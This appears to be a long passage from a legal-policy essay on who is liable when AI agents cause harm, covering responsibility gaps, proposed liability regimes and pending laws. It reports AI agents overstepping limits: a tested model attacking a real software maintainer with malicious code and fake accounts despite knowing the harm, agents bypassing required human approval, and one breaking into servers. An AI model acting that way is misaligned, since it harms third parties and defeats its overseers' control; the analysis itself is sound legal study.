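In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and the commanding officer didn't order the attack. Sparrow thought it made no sense to hold the machine responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, since somebody has to be responsible for deaths in war.

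The main reply is that people chose to deploy a machine they knew to be unpredictable. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day can't predict which hedge will catch fire, but knows that one might. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, likewise want the law to cover people's "choices to use AI in the first place". The people who deployed the machine are to blame if that decision was careless. If it was reasonable, the harm was an accident, and no one has to be to blame for it.

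This is a good reply, but it leaves a smaller problem. Suppose the timetable service blocks an agent, and the agent responds by breaking in and deleting the database. A person who did that on purpose would deserve severe blame. The operator's only fault may be giving the agent tools it didn't need, which deserves much less. Nobody receives the rest of the blame a human vandal would have earned. The volunteers may find this unsatisfying, but it would be unfair to make up the difference by blaming the operator for vandalism.

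Blame for the volunteers' ordinary bill is hard to assign because so many people help cause it. The responsibility gap has little to do with this, since the bill is easy to predict.

### What blame would require of a machine

The fourth step of Matthias's argument needs a defence too. To deserve blame, an AI system would probably need at least three abilities.

An AI agent could be to blame only if it understood what it was doing, including that somebody would get hurt. Current models can describe the consequences of an action in detail, but philosophers disagree about whether a correct description amounts to understanding.

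To be to blame, an AI agent would also need control over its actions. An agent that compares several next steps and picks one has some control, although people chose its goal and trained the model. Training doesn't by itself rule out control, since people don't choose their upbringing either and still have some control over what they do.

The third ability is sensitivity to moral reasons. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divided this into recognising reasons and acting on them. Someone might explain why stealing is wrong and still steal, whatever the reasons against it. Philosophers have long argued over whether psychopaths, who often know which acts other people consider wrong but don't care, are fully to blame for what they do.

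Some people would also require consciousness. A firm can be to blame by List and Pettit's standard, and hardly anyone thinks a firm has feelings of its own. But a firm acts through people who can feel guilty and understand a victim's complaint, so this doesn't prove that an AI system could be to blame without being conscious.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would avoid these questions by asking which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to give an AI system. They would allow "culpability" without deciding whether the system is conscious. But their purpose is to give courts something to sanction, which is closer to liability than to deserving blame.

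### An agent that attacked a stranger

A safety test that went wrong provides some evidence about whether agents are sensitive to harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

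In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The agent had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

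If a mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by restarting the task from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier progress that the model was working from. These clarifications suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The researchers then either let the model carry on, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

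The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. Given about four, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Given all 16, it still attacked the maintainer or prepared to in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 had the relevant facts and could draw the right conclusion from them when asked, but they made no difference to whether it attacked. This is good evidence that it was indifferent in these runs, meaning that it gave no weight to the harm.

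The model's answers are much weaker evidence that it was aware of the harm while attacking, which recklessness would require, because they came from separate runs in which somebody asked it a question. A person who answers correctly usually knew the answer beforehand, but a model may work it out only because it was asked. During attacks, Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, and often wrote nothing about harm. Its written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to what caused its behaviour, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge.

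The model gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured finishing the task. In a person, this behaviour might look like wilful blindness, but nobody has shown that the model suspected the truth.

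In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model seemed able to recognise a moral reason but didn't act on it. It responded far better to the explicit instruction, but following an instruction doesn't show that it cared about the maintainer. In a further 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. In the other runs, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm.

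All these tests were hacking exercises, in which fake targets are common. The follow-up tests were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, possibly because it was better at recognising tests of its behaviour. The study therefore can't establish how an agent would treat the volunteers while looking up a bus.

The incident isn't a clear example of a responsibility gap either. According to Axios, the Institute hadn't told the models to stay off the internet. The Institute now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

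### Judging agents by objective standards

Some legal rules depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when an AI system made the decision. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator. If the chatbot has no knowledge or intentions, the senator may be unable to win.

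Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI systems by objective standards and holding people to those standards. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a rule makes humans liable only when they act recklessly, knowingly or purposely, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. If the rule for humans is already stricter than reasonable care, as it is for a trustee managing someone else's money, the same rule would apply. Replacing an employee with an AI agent would not lower anyone's duty of care.

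Ayres and Balkin would drop the usual mental-state requirements because, they argue, these mainly protect human freedom. People might keep quiet about politicians, for example, if they could be sued for an honest mistake. A program has no such freedom to lose, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

This argument is persuasive for the program, but the firm that supplies it may still become too cautious, for example by making its chatbot refuse to discuss senators at all. Ayres and Balkin consider the public's interest in receiving information, and reply that the law doesn't excuse malicious defamation just because people want to hear it. That reply doesn't fully resolve the problem of overcaution, because they would make firms liable for carelessness as well as malice.

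A court could presume that the agent that copied itself intended to make all those requests. It would then ask whether the developer should have spent $500 on a limit. The presumption adds almost nothing in the case of the volunteers' ordinary bill, because intending to look up a bus time isn't wrong.

### Using an agent's traits as evidence

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also want to hold people responsible, but they would look more closely at the agent. They describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can say the request was innocent.

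Mukherjee and Chang would have a court examine three observable traits:

- how strongly the agent pursues a goal, as a stand-in for intent
- how well it predicts the results of its actions, as a stand-in for foresight
- what safeguards it has, as a stand-in for the standard of care

The court would put these findings in a diagram of how the people, firms and AI systems affected one another, and use the diagram to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. Treating the agent as if it had intentions would be a legal fiction, a pretence that lets the court see the human choices behind the agent's behaviour.

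The idea has a precedent in Roman law, which didn't recognise slaves as legal persons but let a slave do business with a fund that the master provided. Creditors could recover up to the value of the fund from the master, or the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal.

This approach is most convincing for safeguards, since somebody decided whether to include them. It is harder to attribute an agent's foresight to a person, because an agent may predict that its requests will overload a server its operator has never heard of. Similarly, Mythos 5's answers might help show that Anthropic could have built a check in which the model was asked about harm before it acted, but they wouldn't show that a particular customer foresaw an attack.

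### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think holding people responsible won't be enough, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human sees. They want the law to give agents incentives directly. To do that, courts must be able to tell one agent from another.

In their opening example, a man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. It launches 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and it isn't clear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or 18.

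Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out an agent, or a group of agents, with lasting and consistent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", to provide both.

1. Identifiable humans own the company, but AI agents run it. It can hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.
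2. The owners give an AI manager a secure digital certificate. Only actions that carry the certificate count as the company's, and the manager can give other agents limited permission to use it.
3. The agents need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals. The manager therefore has a reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own, and badly run companies eventually run out of money.
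4. If the company harms someone, it pays damages and has less to spend on its goals. Its agents therefore have a reason to prevent harm, even if they don't care about the victims.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an A-corp doesn't require its agents to be conscious. It could therefore be liable even if no AI system can deserve blame.

The weakness of penalizing agents financially is that they might not respond as predicted. Mythos 5 paid little attention to harm but stopped at practical obstacles, so a financial penalty might influence such a model more than an appeal to the victim's interests would. But the model would have to anticipate a lawsuit that might come months later, and an agent that exists for twenty minutes and has no goals beyond its task would lose nothing from that lawsuit.

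### A million copies

Near-identical copies make it hard to treat an agent as a wrongdoer. Suppose a million copies of one agent each do $1 of damage a year. One firm may run them all, or a million people may run one each.

| Proposal | One firm runs every copy | A million people run one copy each |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | The court asks whether the firm took reasonable care over $1,000,000 of harm | The court judges the designer on the whole harm and each operator on $1 |
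| Mukherjee and Chang | The copies' shared traits are evidence about the firm | The traits are evidence about the developer, but don't distinguish one operator from another |
| Arbel and colleagues | One A-corp could owe $1,000,000 | A million A-corps could owe $1 each |

The first two proposals don't require a court to decide how many agents there are. Under the third, the court counts companies rather than copies, so the number of defendants depends on who set the companies up. If the firm behind scaffold A ran its 30,000 agents through one A-corp, the volunteers could claim $438,000 a year from a single defendant. If each operator owned a separate A-corp, the volunteers could finally identify the operators, but would still have to collect $14.60 from each. A firm that expected lawsuits would have good reason to split its agents among many A-corps, unless the law stopped it.

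Copies also make it hard to know what blaming an agent would involve. Deleting the copy that did the damage would leave 999,999 others that might do the same. Retraining the model would change them all, including those that had harmed nobody, so it would make sense as a repair rather than a punishment.

### Would legal personhood let people off?

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties, such as a human or a company. The usual objection to making AI agents legal persons is that it would help people avoid responsibility. Suppose an operator puts $1,000 into an A-corp, and its agents do $50,000 of damage. The victims would lose $49,000 unless they could recover it from somebody else. Arbel and colleagues would let them pursue the human owners if the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm. But victims would have to prove this, and a law requiring each A-corp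 to carry insurance could protect them better.

Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a new paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has recognised non-human persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have all acted through human officeholders whom courts could find, question and replace. An AI agent can act with no such person in charge, so personhood alone would let victims sue the agent but would not give them anyone to question.

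Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly conclude in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and decide whom to attribute it to, without making the system a legal person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

The best case for personhood is an agent that no one owns or operates. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no human to sue. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or shut down its software. But this doesn't apply to the timetable agents, which all have living operators. It would be a mistake to shield those operators from liability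 because a few other agents have no owner.

### California's law against blaming the AI

California has blocked the simplest way of shifting blame to an agent. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) cites cases in which AI encouraged children to harm themselves or commit suicide.

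The ban is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. Defendants can still raise any other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer of the agent that copied itself couldn't argue that it isn't liable because the agent did it, but it could argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the copying. Both arguments rely on the agent's unpredictability, and the law doesn't specify how judges should distinguish them.

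The law also doesn't make anyone newly liable. Californians were already liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill explains. The volunteers would still have to prove carelessness and persuade a court to compensate a purely financial loss. An operator whose agent costs the volunteers 4 cents a day can still argue that its share of the harm was tiny, so it doesn't need the forbidden defence.

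The law also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between those who develop, modify and use an agent. The developer of scaffold A and the operators can blame each other. If a legislature created A-corps, both might blame them too, because the law lets defendants present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity".

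## Which duties should operators, scaffold developers and model providers bear?

Operators can blame the developer of scaffold A for the default setting, the developer can blame operators for running the agents, and both can blame the company that supplies the model. Lawmakers could settle much of this dispute in advance by giving each party its own duties. The usual reasons for giving a party a duty are that it controls the danger, knows about it, profits from it or can afford to repair the damage.

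### What each party controls and can see

Each operator in the timetable example controls one agent, sees only that agent's results, and benefits from the bus times. Most could afford their $14.60 a year, but hardly any could pay for a $1,000,000 outage.

The developer of scaffold A controls the default setting for 30,000 agents. It can see their combined traffic only if the software sends data back, which free software often doesn't. How much the developer earns and can pay depends on whether it is a company or a hobbyist.

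A model provider can change how its model behaves in every scaffold. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also see what agents on different scaffolds have in common, and suspend accounts. But it can't see the volunteers' server bill, so needless checks look like ordinary use. Providers also earn money from those checks, because they commonly charge by the amount of text their models process. This is a reason to make them share the cost and not to rely on them to look for waste.

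Only the volunteers can see the total load on their service, and they don't know who is causing it. A duty to notice the total harm would therefore be useless for operators. Scaffold developers and model providers, however, could get the information they lack with little effort by publishing an address for complaints and investigating the ones they receive.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm depends on access to information, such as safety test results, and on the power to change an agent's design or operation. Kolt prefers these criteria to culpability because people who design and run agents could excuse themselves by pointing to the agents' autonomy.

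The two criteria can favour different parties. A hobbyist who wrote scaffold A could fix the default but couldn't pay for the outage. The model provider could pay for it but has no way to change the default. One party could have the duty to prevent the harm and another the duty to pay for it, but the first would then have less reason to prevent it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law should therefore usually make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Between the developer of scaffold A and its operators, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider, because it can do for $20,000 what would cost the operators $450,000.

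Under Hand's formula, a court must decide whether a particular precaution was worth its cost. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed giving courts the easier task of deciding only which party was in the best position to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and act on the result. That party would pay for the harm even if it had been careful, so it would have a reason to find the best precaution itself.

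The victim may be the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose each website could protect itself by limiting automated visitors for $3,000 a year. A scaffold developer could prevent the same harm for $20,000 by changing a default, and a model provider could prevent it for $1,000,000 by training its model to reuse pages it has already fetched. Which option is cheapest depends on how many websites and scaffolds are involved.

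| How widespread the problem is | Cost if websites prevent it | Cost if scaffold developers prevent it | Cost if the model provider prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaffold burdens one website | **$3,000** | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One scaffold burdens 1,000 websites | $3,000,000 | **$20,000** | $1,000,000 |
| 200 scaffolds burden 1,000 websites | $3,000,000 | $4,000,000 | **$1,000,000** |

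Many diffuse harms have many victims, so defences that are a small burden for each victim can be a large burden in total. A bad default in one scaffold is a reason to give its developer a duty, but if most scaffolds have the same fault, it may be better to give the duty to the model provider.

Courts applying the test may not know what each precaution costs, especially if only the company that would pay for it knows. The test also ignores fairness. In the first row of the table, the volunteers would have to spend $3,000 defending a free service against people who profit from it. Lawmakers could instead let the volunteers install the limit and require the developer to pay for it.

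### Alice's assistant

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened more than 20 people to discuss who should be responsible for harm caused by AI agents. They came from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises their discussions of civil liability but does not recommend specific policies. Its main example is an invented case about a user called Alice.

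Company Y sells a personal assistant that can operate a web browser. Its terms of use make users responsible for whatever the agent does and warn that it may take unexpected actions. Alice gives the agent a secure link to a document containing her name, phone number and credit card details, with a payment limit. Cloud company Z stores the document. With each new task, Alice tells the agent to ask permission before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly said otherwise.

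One day she asks it to sign up for a popular class when bookings open at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get her details. The break-in prolongs the downtime and costs Z money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the break-in a high-impact action that would normally need Alice's permission. But Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full, so it went ahead.

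IMDA's group went through what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, safety tests, the model's built-in limits | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose known weaknesses |
| Maker of the browser tool | How the tool works and who can use it | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful, although the tool worked correctly |
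| Company Y, which built the agent | The scaffold, its instructions, its tools and its approval features | Test whether the agent obeys users and avoids illegal acts, add safeguards, and warn of remaining risks |
| Alice | The task, the permissions and her own supervision | Ask the agent to seek permission, which she did, and watch what it was doing |
| Z | Its own security | Take standard security measures, which it did, and perhaps block agents |
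| Z's other customers | Where they kept their documents | Almost nothing |

The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". It doubted that such a user should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly, since someone who had to stay up until midnight to supervise the booking might as well make it herself.

The break-in could have happened even if everyone took reasonable care. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will obey every instruction, and Company Y's tests could miss a rare failure. A better instruction from Alice probably wouldn't have helped, since the agent apparently considered her instruction and set it aside. However, the group cautioned that an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour.

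A member of the group described a similar real incident. A coding agent had fixed a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

Both cases suggest that asking an agent to wait for permission is a weak safeguard. A scaffold that stopped the agent after a failed login, whatever the model output next, might have prevented the break-in. Whether Company Y was careless therefore depends partly on whether it could have built such a limit at a reasonable cost. IMDA's group found it hard to say what level of safeguards would be reasonable for an agent designed to work out the details itself.

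### Negligence or strict liability?

Z and its customers would have trouble winning a negligence claim. Singapore law requires a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and Company Y has no obvious relationship with strangers whose files happen to be on a server. A court might worry about creating a duty to the whole world. The claimants' best reply is that Company Y intends large numbers of people to use its product and can expect it to affect outsiders.

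The victims would also have to show that the harm wasn't too remote. Breaking into a server is a disproportionate way to book a class, so Company Y could argue that nobody would have foreseen it. The group considered the reply that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, but thought foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless a court could identify a definite type of harm.

Under one version of strict liability that the group considered, the model provider, Company Y and the deployer would be liable together. The victims could claim from any of them, and the three would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Dividing the cost could take years of technical argument, so the law might require one designated party to pay the victims first.

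This would be much better for Z and its customers, who couldn't realistically find out whether the training, the scaffold or the prompt was at fault. But members of the group disagreed about whether strict liability was suitable. Some feared that firms would stay out of a market in which one mistake could lead to unlimited claims. Others thought that users would become careless if someone else always paid, and that strict liability would treat careful developers the same as careless ones. This last objection is weaker than it looks because, as with the blasting firm, careful developers should have fewer accidents to pay for.

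Compromises include limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the amount owed, and covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. A one-step limit might cover Z but not the customers whose documents leaked. Most of the group thought existing law could deal with many cases, although proving a claim would be slow and expensive for victims.

### From one agent to thousands

Alice's case concerns one agent that did something plainly wrong. Two things change when a company runs thousands of agents.

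Rare accidents become predictable over enough tasks, as they were for the provider whose model ran 10 million a day. Alice might never see a break-in, but if Company Y's agents caused ten a month, the company could not claim for long that they were unforeseeable. This is a good reason to require Company Y and the model provider to look for patterns across users and act on them, and to require much less of Alice.

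Agents can also do harm without misbehaving. Imagine that none of the agents breaks in, but 10,000 of them try to reload their users' documents every second while Z is restarting its servers, and the restart fails. None of the agents did anything illegal or disobeyed its user, and if an agent had asked Alice for permission to try again, she would have said yes. Most of the safeguards in the table above would not help here, but Company Y could make its agents wait longer between attempts, or Z could queue their requests.

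### Who chose the harmful step?

*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao, proposes dividing responsibility according to how the person and the AI worked together. In the easiest case, a person directs the AI system step by step, so the system is a tool and the ordinary rules on defective products apply.

People sometimes follow an AI system's advice, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would blame the lawyers most if ChatGPT had labelled the citations as unverified, but would hold the developer partly liable if ChatGPT had presented them as real decisions from a database.

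A person using an agent more often sets the goal and lets the agent choose the means. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares someone in this position to a client who hires an independent contractor and usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would instead fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such a promise without asking.

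Finally, an agent may abandon the person's goal for another, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging a user to harm themselves. Yao likens this to an employee who leaves work on a private errand, for which the employer isn't liable. The user would not be liable either, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

Courts would use the agent's log to categorize each harmful step. In Alice's case, the break-in was a means to the goal she had set, so the contractor rule would protect her. Company Y would then have to explain why its agent could go ahead without confirmation.

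Yao would require developers to make agents ask before high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs were missing, a court could presume that their contents would have counted against whoever should have kept them. These are sensible duties for the Davos agent.

Requiring operators to confirm high-risk actions wouldn't work for the timetable agents. High-risk actions include those that affect third parties, and every check costs the volunteers a tenth of a cent. If that counts as an effect, operators would have to approve 2 million checks a day, and if it is too small to count, no check would ever need approval. A limit on how many times an agent may use a tool, which Yao mentions as one way to keep an agent on course, would be much more useful.

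The contractor comparison has another weakness. Kolt quotes a warning that if people are less liable for agents they don't control, operators can escape liability by failing to control them. An operator who writes "get me bus times" would face less liability than one who carefully specifies how to get them. Yao partly avoids this problem by reducing protection for users who knowingly give an agent sweeping authority. Kolt would go further by borrowing another rule from agency law, which makes people liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising those who act for them.

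But Kolt points out that borrowing the standard of care could also cause a problem. The law expects more from agents with special skills. If it held specialised AI agents to a higher standard than general ones, large companies might stop building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies with less money for safety.

### Treating many agents as a firm

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that lawmakers could hold groups of AI agents responsible for harm, much as companies are held responsible for what their staff do. They are mainly concerned that many limited agents could together become as capable as a single very advanced AI system without anyone having planned it, and that testing each agent separately might miss this.

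One proposal is for agents to deal with one another in a controlled market. To enter it, each agent would need an identity tied to a verified human or corporate owner. Agents doing high-stakes work would have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found they had acted maliciously or negligently. If activity suddenly rose, automatic "circuit breakers" could raise prices, slow down particular agents or pause the whole market.

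The market would also charge agents for burdens they put on others. For example, an agent that added text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text duplicated what was already there, because duplicates make the database slower and less accurate. A small charge on each interaction could discourage agents from sending rapid repeated requests, as in the timetable problem. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such charges have drawbacks.

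The comparison with a firm is weaker because the 50,000 operators in the timetable example have no shared assets or managers. A law that treated them as a firm would first have to create a fund. A deposit of $20 from each operator would cover a $1,000,000 outage, but the volunteers' website is on the open internet, where no one can require visitors to pay a deposit. Deposits would work better on a platform whose owner can refuse entry, though the owner would then need duties too, since it could abuse its power.

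Anita Srinivasan makes proposals on records and identity that would help victims trace an agent, and suggests rules for dividing liability when one firm's agent coordinates others.

| Proposal | Operator | Scaffold developer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Acting with AI* | Avoid giving an agent sweeping authority, and check professional advice | Require confirmation, show uncertainty, check the agent's course and keep logs | No separate duties |
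| Kolt | Choose and supervise agents carefully | Prevent harm through the agent's design | Prevent harm through training, and help pay for it |
| Srinivasan | No specific duties | Record handoffs, give agents a verifiable identity, and perhaps answer first for agents they coordinate | No separate duties |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Register as the owner, and provide deposits or insurance | Have the agent certified as safe | No separate duties |

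Most of these proposals treat the company that builds an agent and the company that trains its model as one developer. Singapore's discussion paper is more useful here because it assigns general risks, such as a tendency to break the law, to model providers, and the risks of a particular use to those closer to the user. By that division, the scaffold developer is responsible for the wasteful default.

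### Existing laws and proposed ones

The European Union's AI Act assigns different duties to providers and deployers. Its strictest rules for finished systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that looks up bus times. IMDA notes that people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers. Most of the 50,000 operators would therefore have no duties as deployers, and neither would Alice. The Act does impose obligations on anyone who substantially modifies certain AI systems, as Kolt points out, so a company can't always avoid responsibility by building on someone else's product.

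California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires companies that develop the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Millions of unrelated small harms from one model wouldn't meet that definition, even if they added up to $2 billion of damage.

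The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts doubt current law is enough. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether the model's developer or the business that used it would be to blame. Gabriel Weil warned that agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable. In December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also found gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

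The preference for lawsuits is even less suitable for diffuse harms, since few victims would sue over them.

Several bills before Congress would change the law in different ways. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Operators would be liable for recklessness, and developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The test for developers is close to negligence. This division is sensible because the developer is more likely than the operator to know what the agent can do. The bill could help Z, but not the volunteers, since requesting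 a public web page isn't hacking.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The 2025 AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. Grounds for a lawsuit would include defective design and failure to warn, and the federal government, states or private parties could sue (Senate Judiciary Committee, *One Pager AI LEAD Act*).

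Other drafts rely more on regulation. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A House draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

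Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), so his bill may not pass. None of these bills seems aimed at harms like the volunteers' costs, which involve no break-in by an agent and no catastrophe.

### Models that anyone can download

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can suspend the account of a user who does harm. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run the model on their own computer, where the provider cannot suspend them. People can also remove the model's safeguards, as 葉 notes. But more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban models with published weights, arguing that these models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent.

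Under Kolt's first criterion, a provider of an open-weight model should have strong duties before release, when it can still train and test the model, and weaker duties afterwards. Strict liability like that in Trahan's draft could be very harsh on such a provider if it covered everything strangers later did with the model. Someone who removes the safeguards should take over the provider's duties for what happens afterwards.

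Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company rather than on their own machines. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, treat the company that hosts a model as separate from the one that trained it. A host can keep records and suspend accounts even if it didn't help train the model, so it should have the duties that depend on those powers.

Duties that apply to the scaffold are less affected. The default in scaffold A determines how often an agent checks the timetable, whether the model runs in a data centre or on a private computer. Yao and Srinivasan's proposed rules also still make sense, because a scaffold can keep a log or carry an identity with any model. But someone who runs both the model and the scaffold privately can switch these features off.

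### Volunteers who build scaffolds

Suppose a programmer wrote scaffold A and gives it away. The programmer is still the cheapest cost avoider for the default setting, but a $20,000 repair is a lot to ask of someone who earns nothing from the software. Secure logs, certification, insurance and legal defense could cost far more. The EU's exemption for non-commercial free software would at least protect the programmer from product liability claims.

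Some duties require little time or money. The programmer could choose a modest checking interval when writing the software, publish a contact address, and either fix a serious problem or warn users about it. Ignoring several detailed complaints would be hard to defend, even for an unpaid programmer. For more expensive duties, it would be fairer to ask companies that profit from the scaffold, such as the model provider, to contribute.

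Volunteers may also abandon their projects. If the programmer stops maintaining scaffold A, 30,000 agents could keep using the old default, and a duty to update the software would achieve nothing. The model provider could then tell operators to change the setting, and could slow down the accounts of those who didn't. Lawmakers should therefore require someone else to step in, at least when a hosted model makes this possible.

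### Contracts that pass the risk to users

Company Y's terms make Alice responsible for everything the agent does, but they don't bind Z, so Z can still sue Company Y. If Z won $200,000, Company Y might try to recover it from Alice. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the user with most of the risk. Some of its members also thought that a disclaimer could affect whether Company Y owed Z a duty of care.

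A contract is a good way to divide responsibility when both sides understand the risk and can negotiate. A bank that buys an agent can demand better terms or insure itself. Alice can only accept the terms or go without the agent, and a warning that it "may sometimes take unexpected actions" doesn't help her avoid a break-in. Singapore and other countries already restrict some unfair contract terms. Kolt's criteria also count against passing the loss to Alice, who has the least power to prevent it and the least money to cover it.

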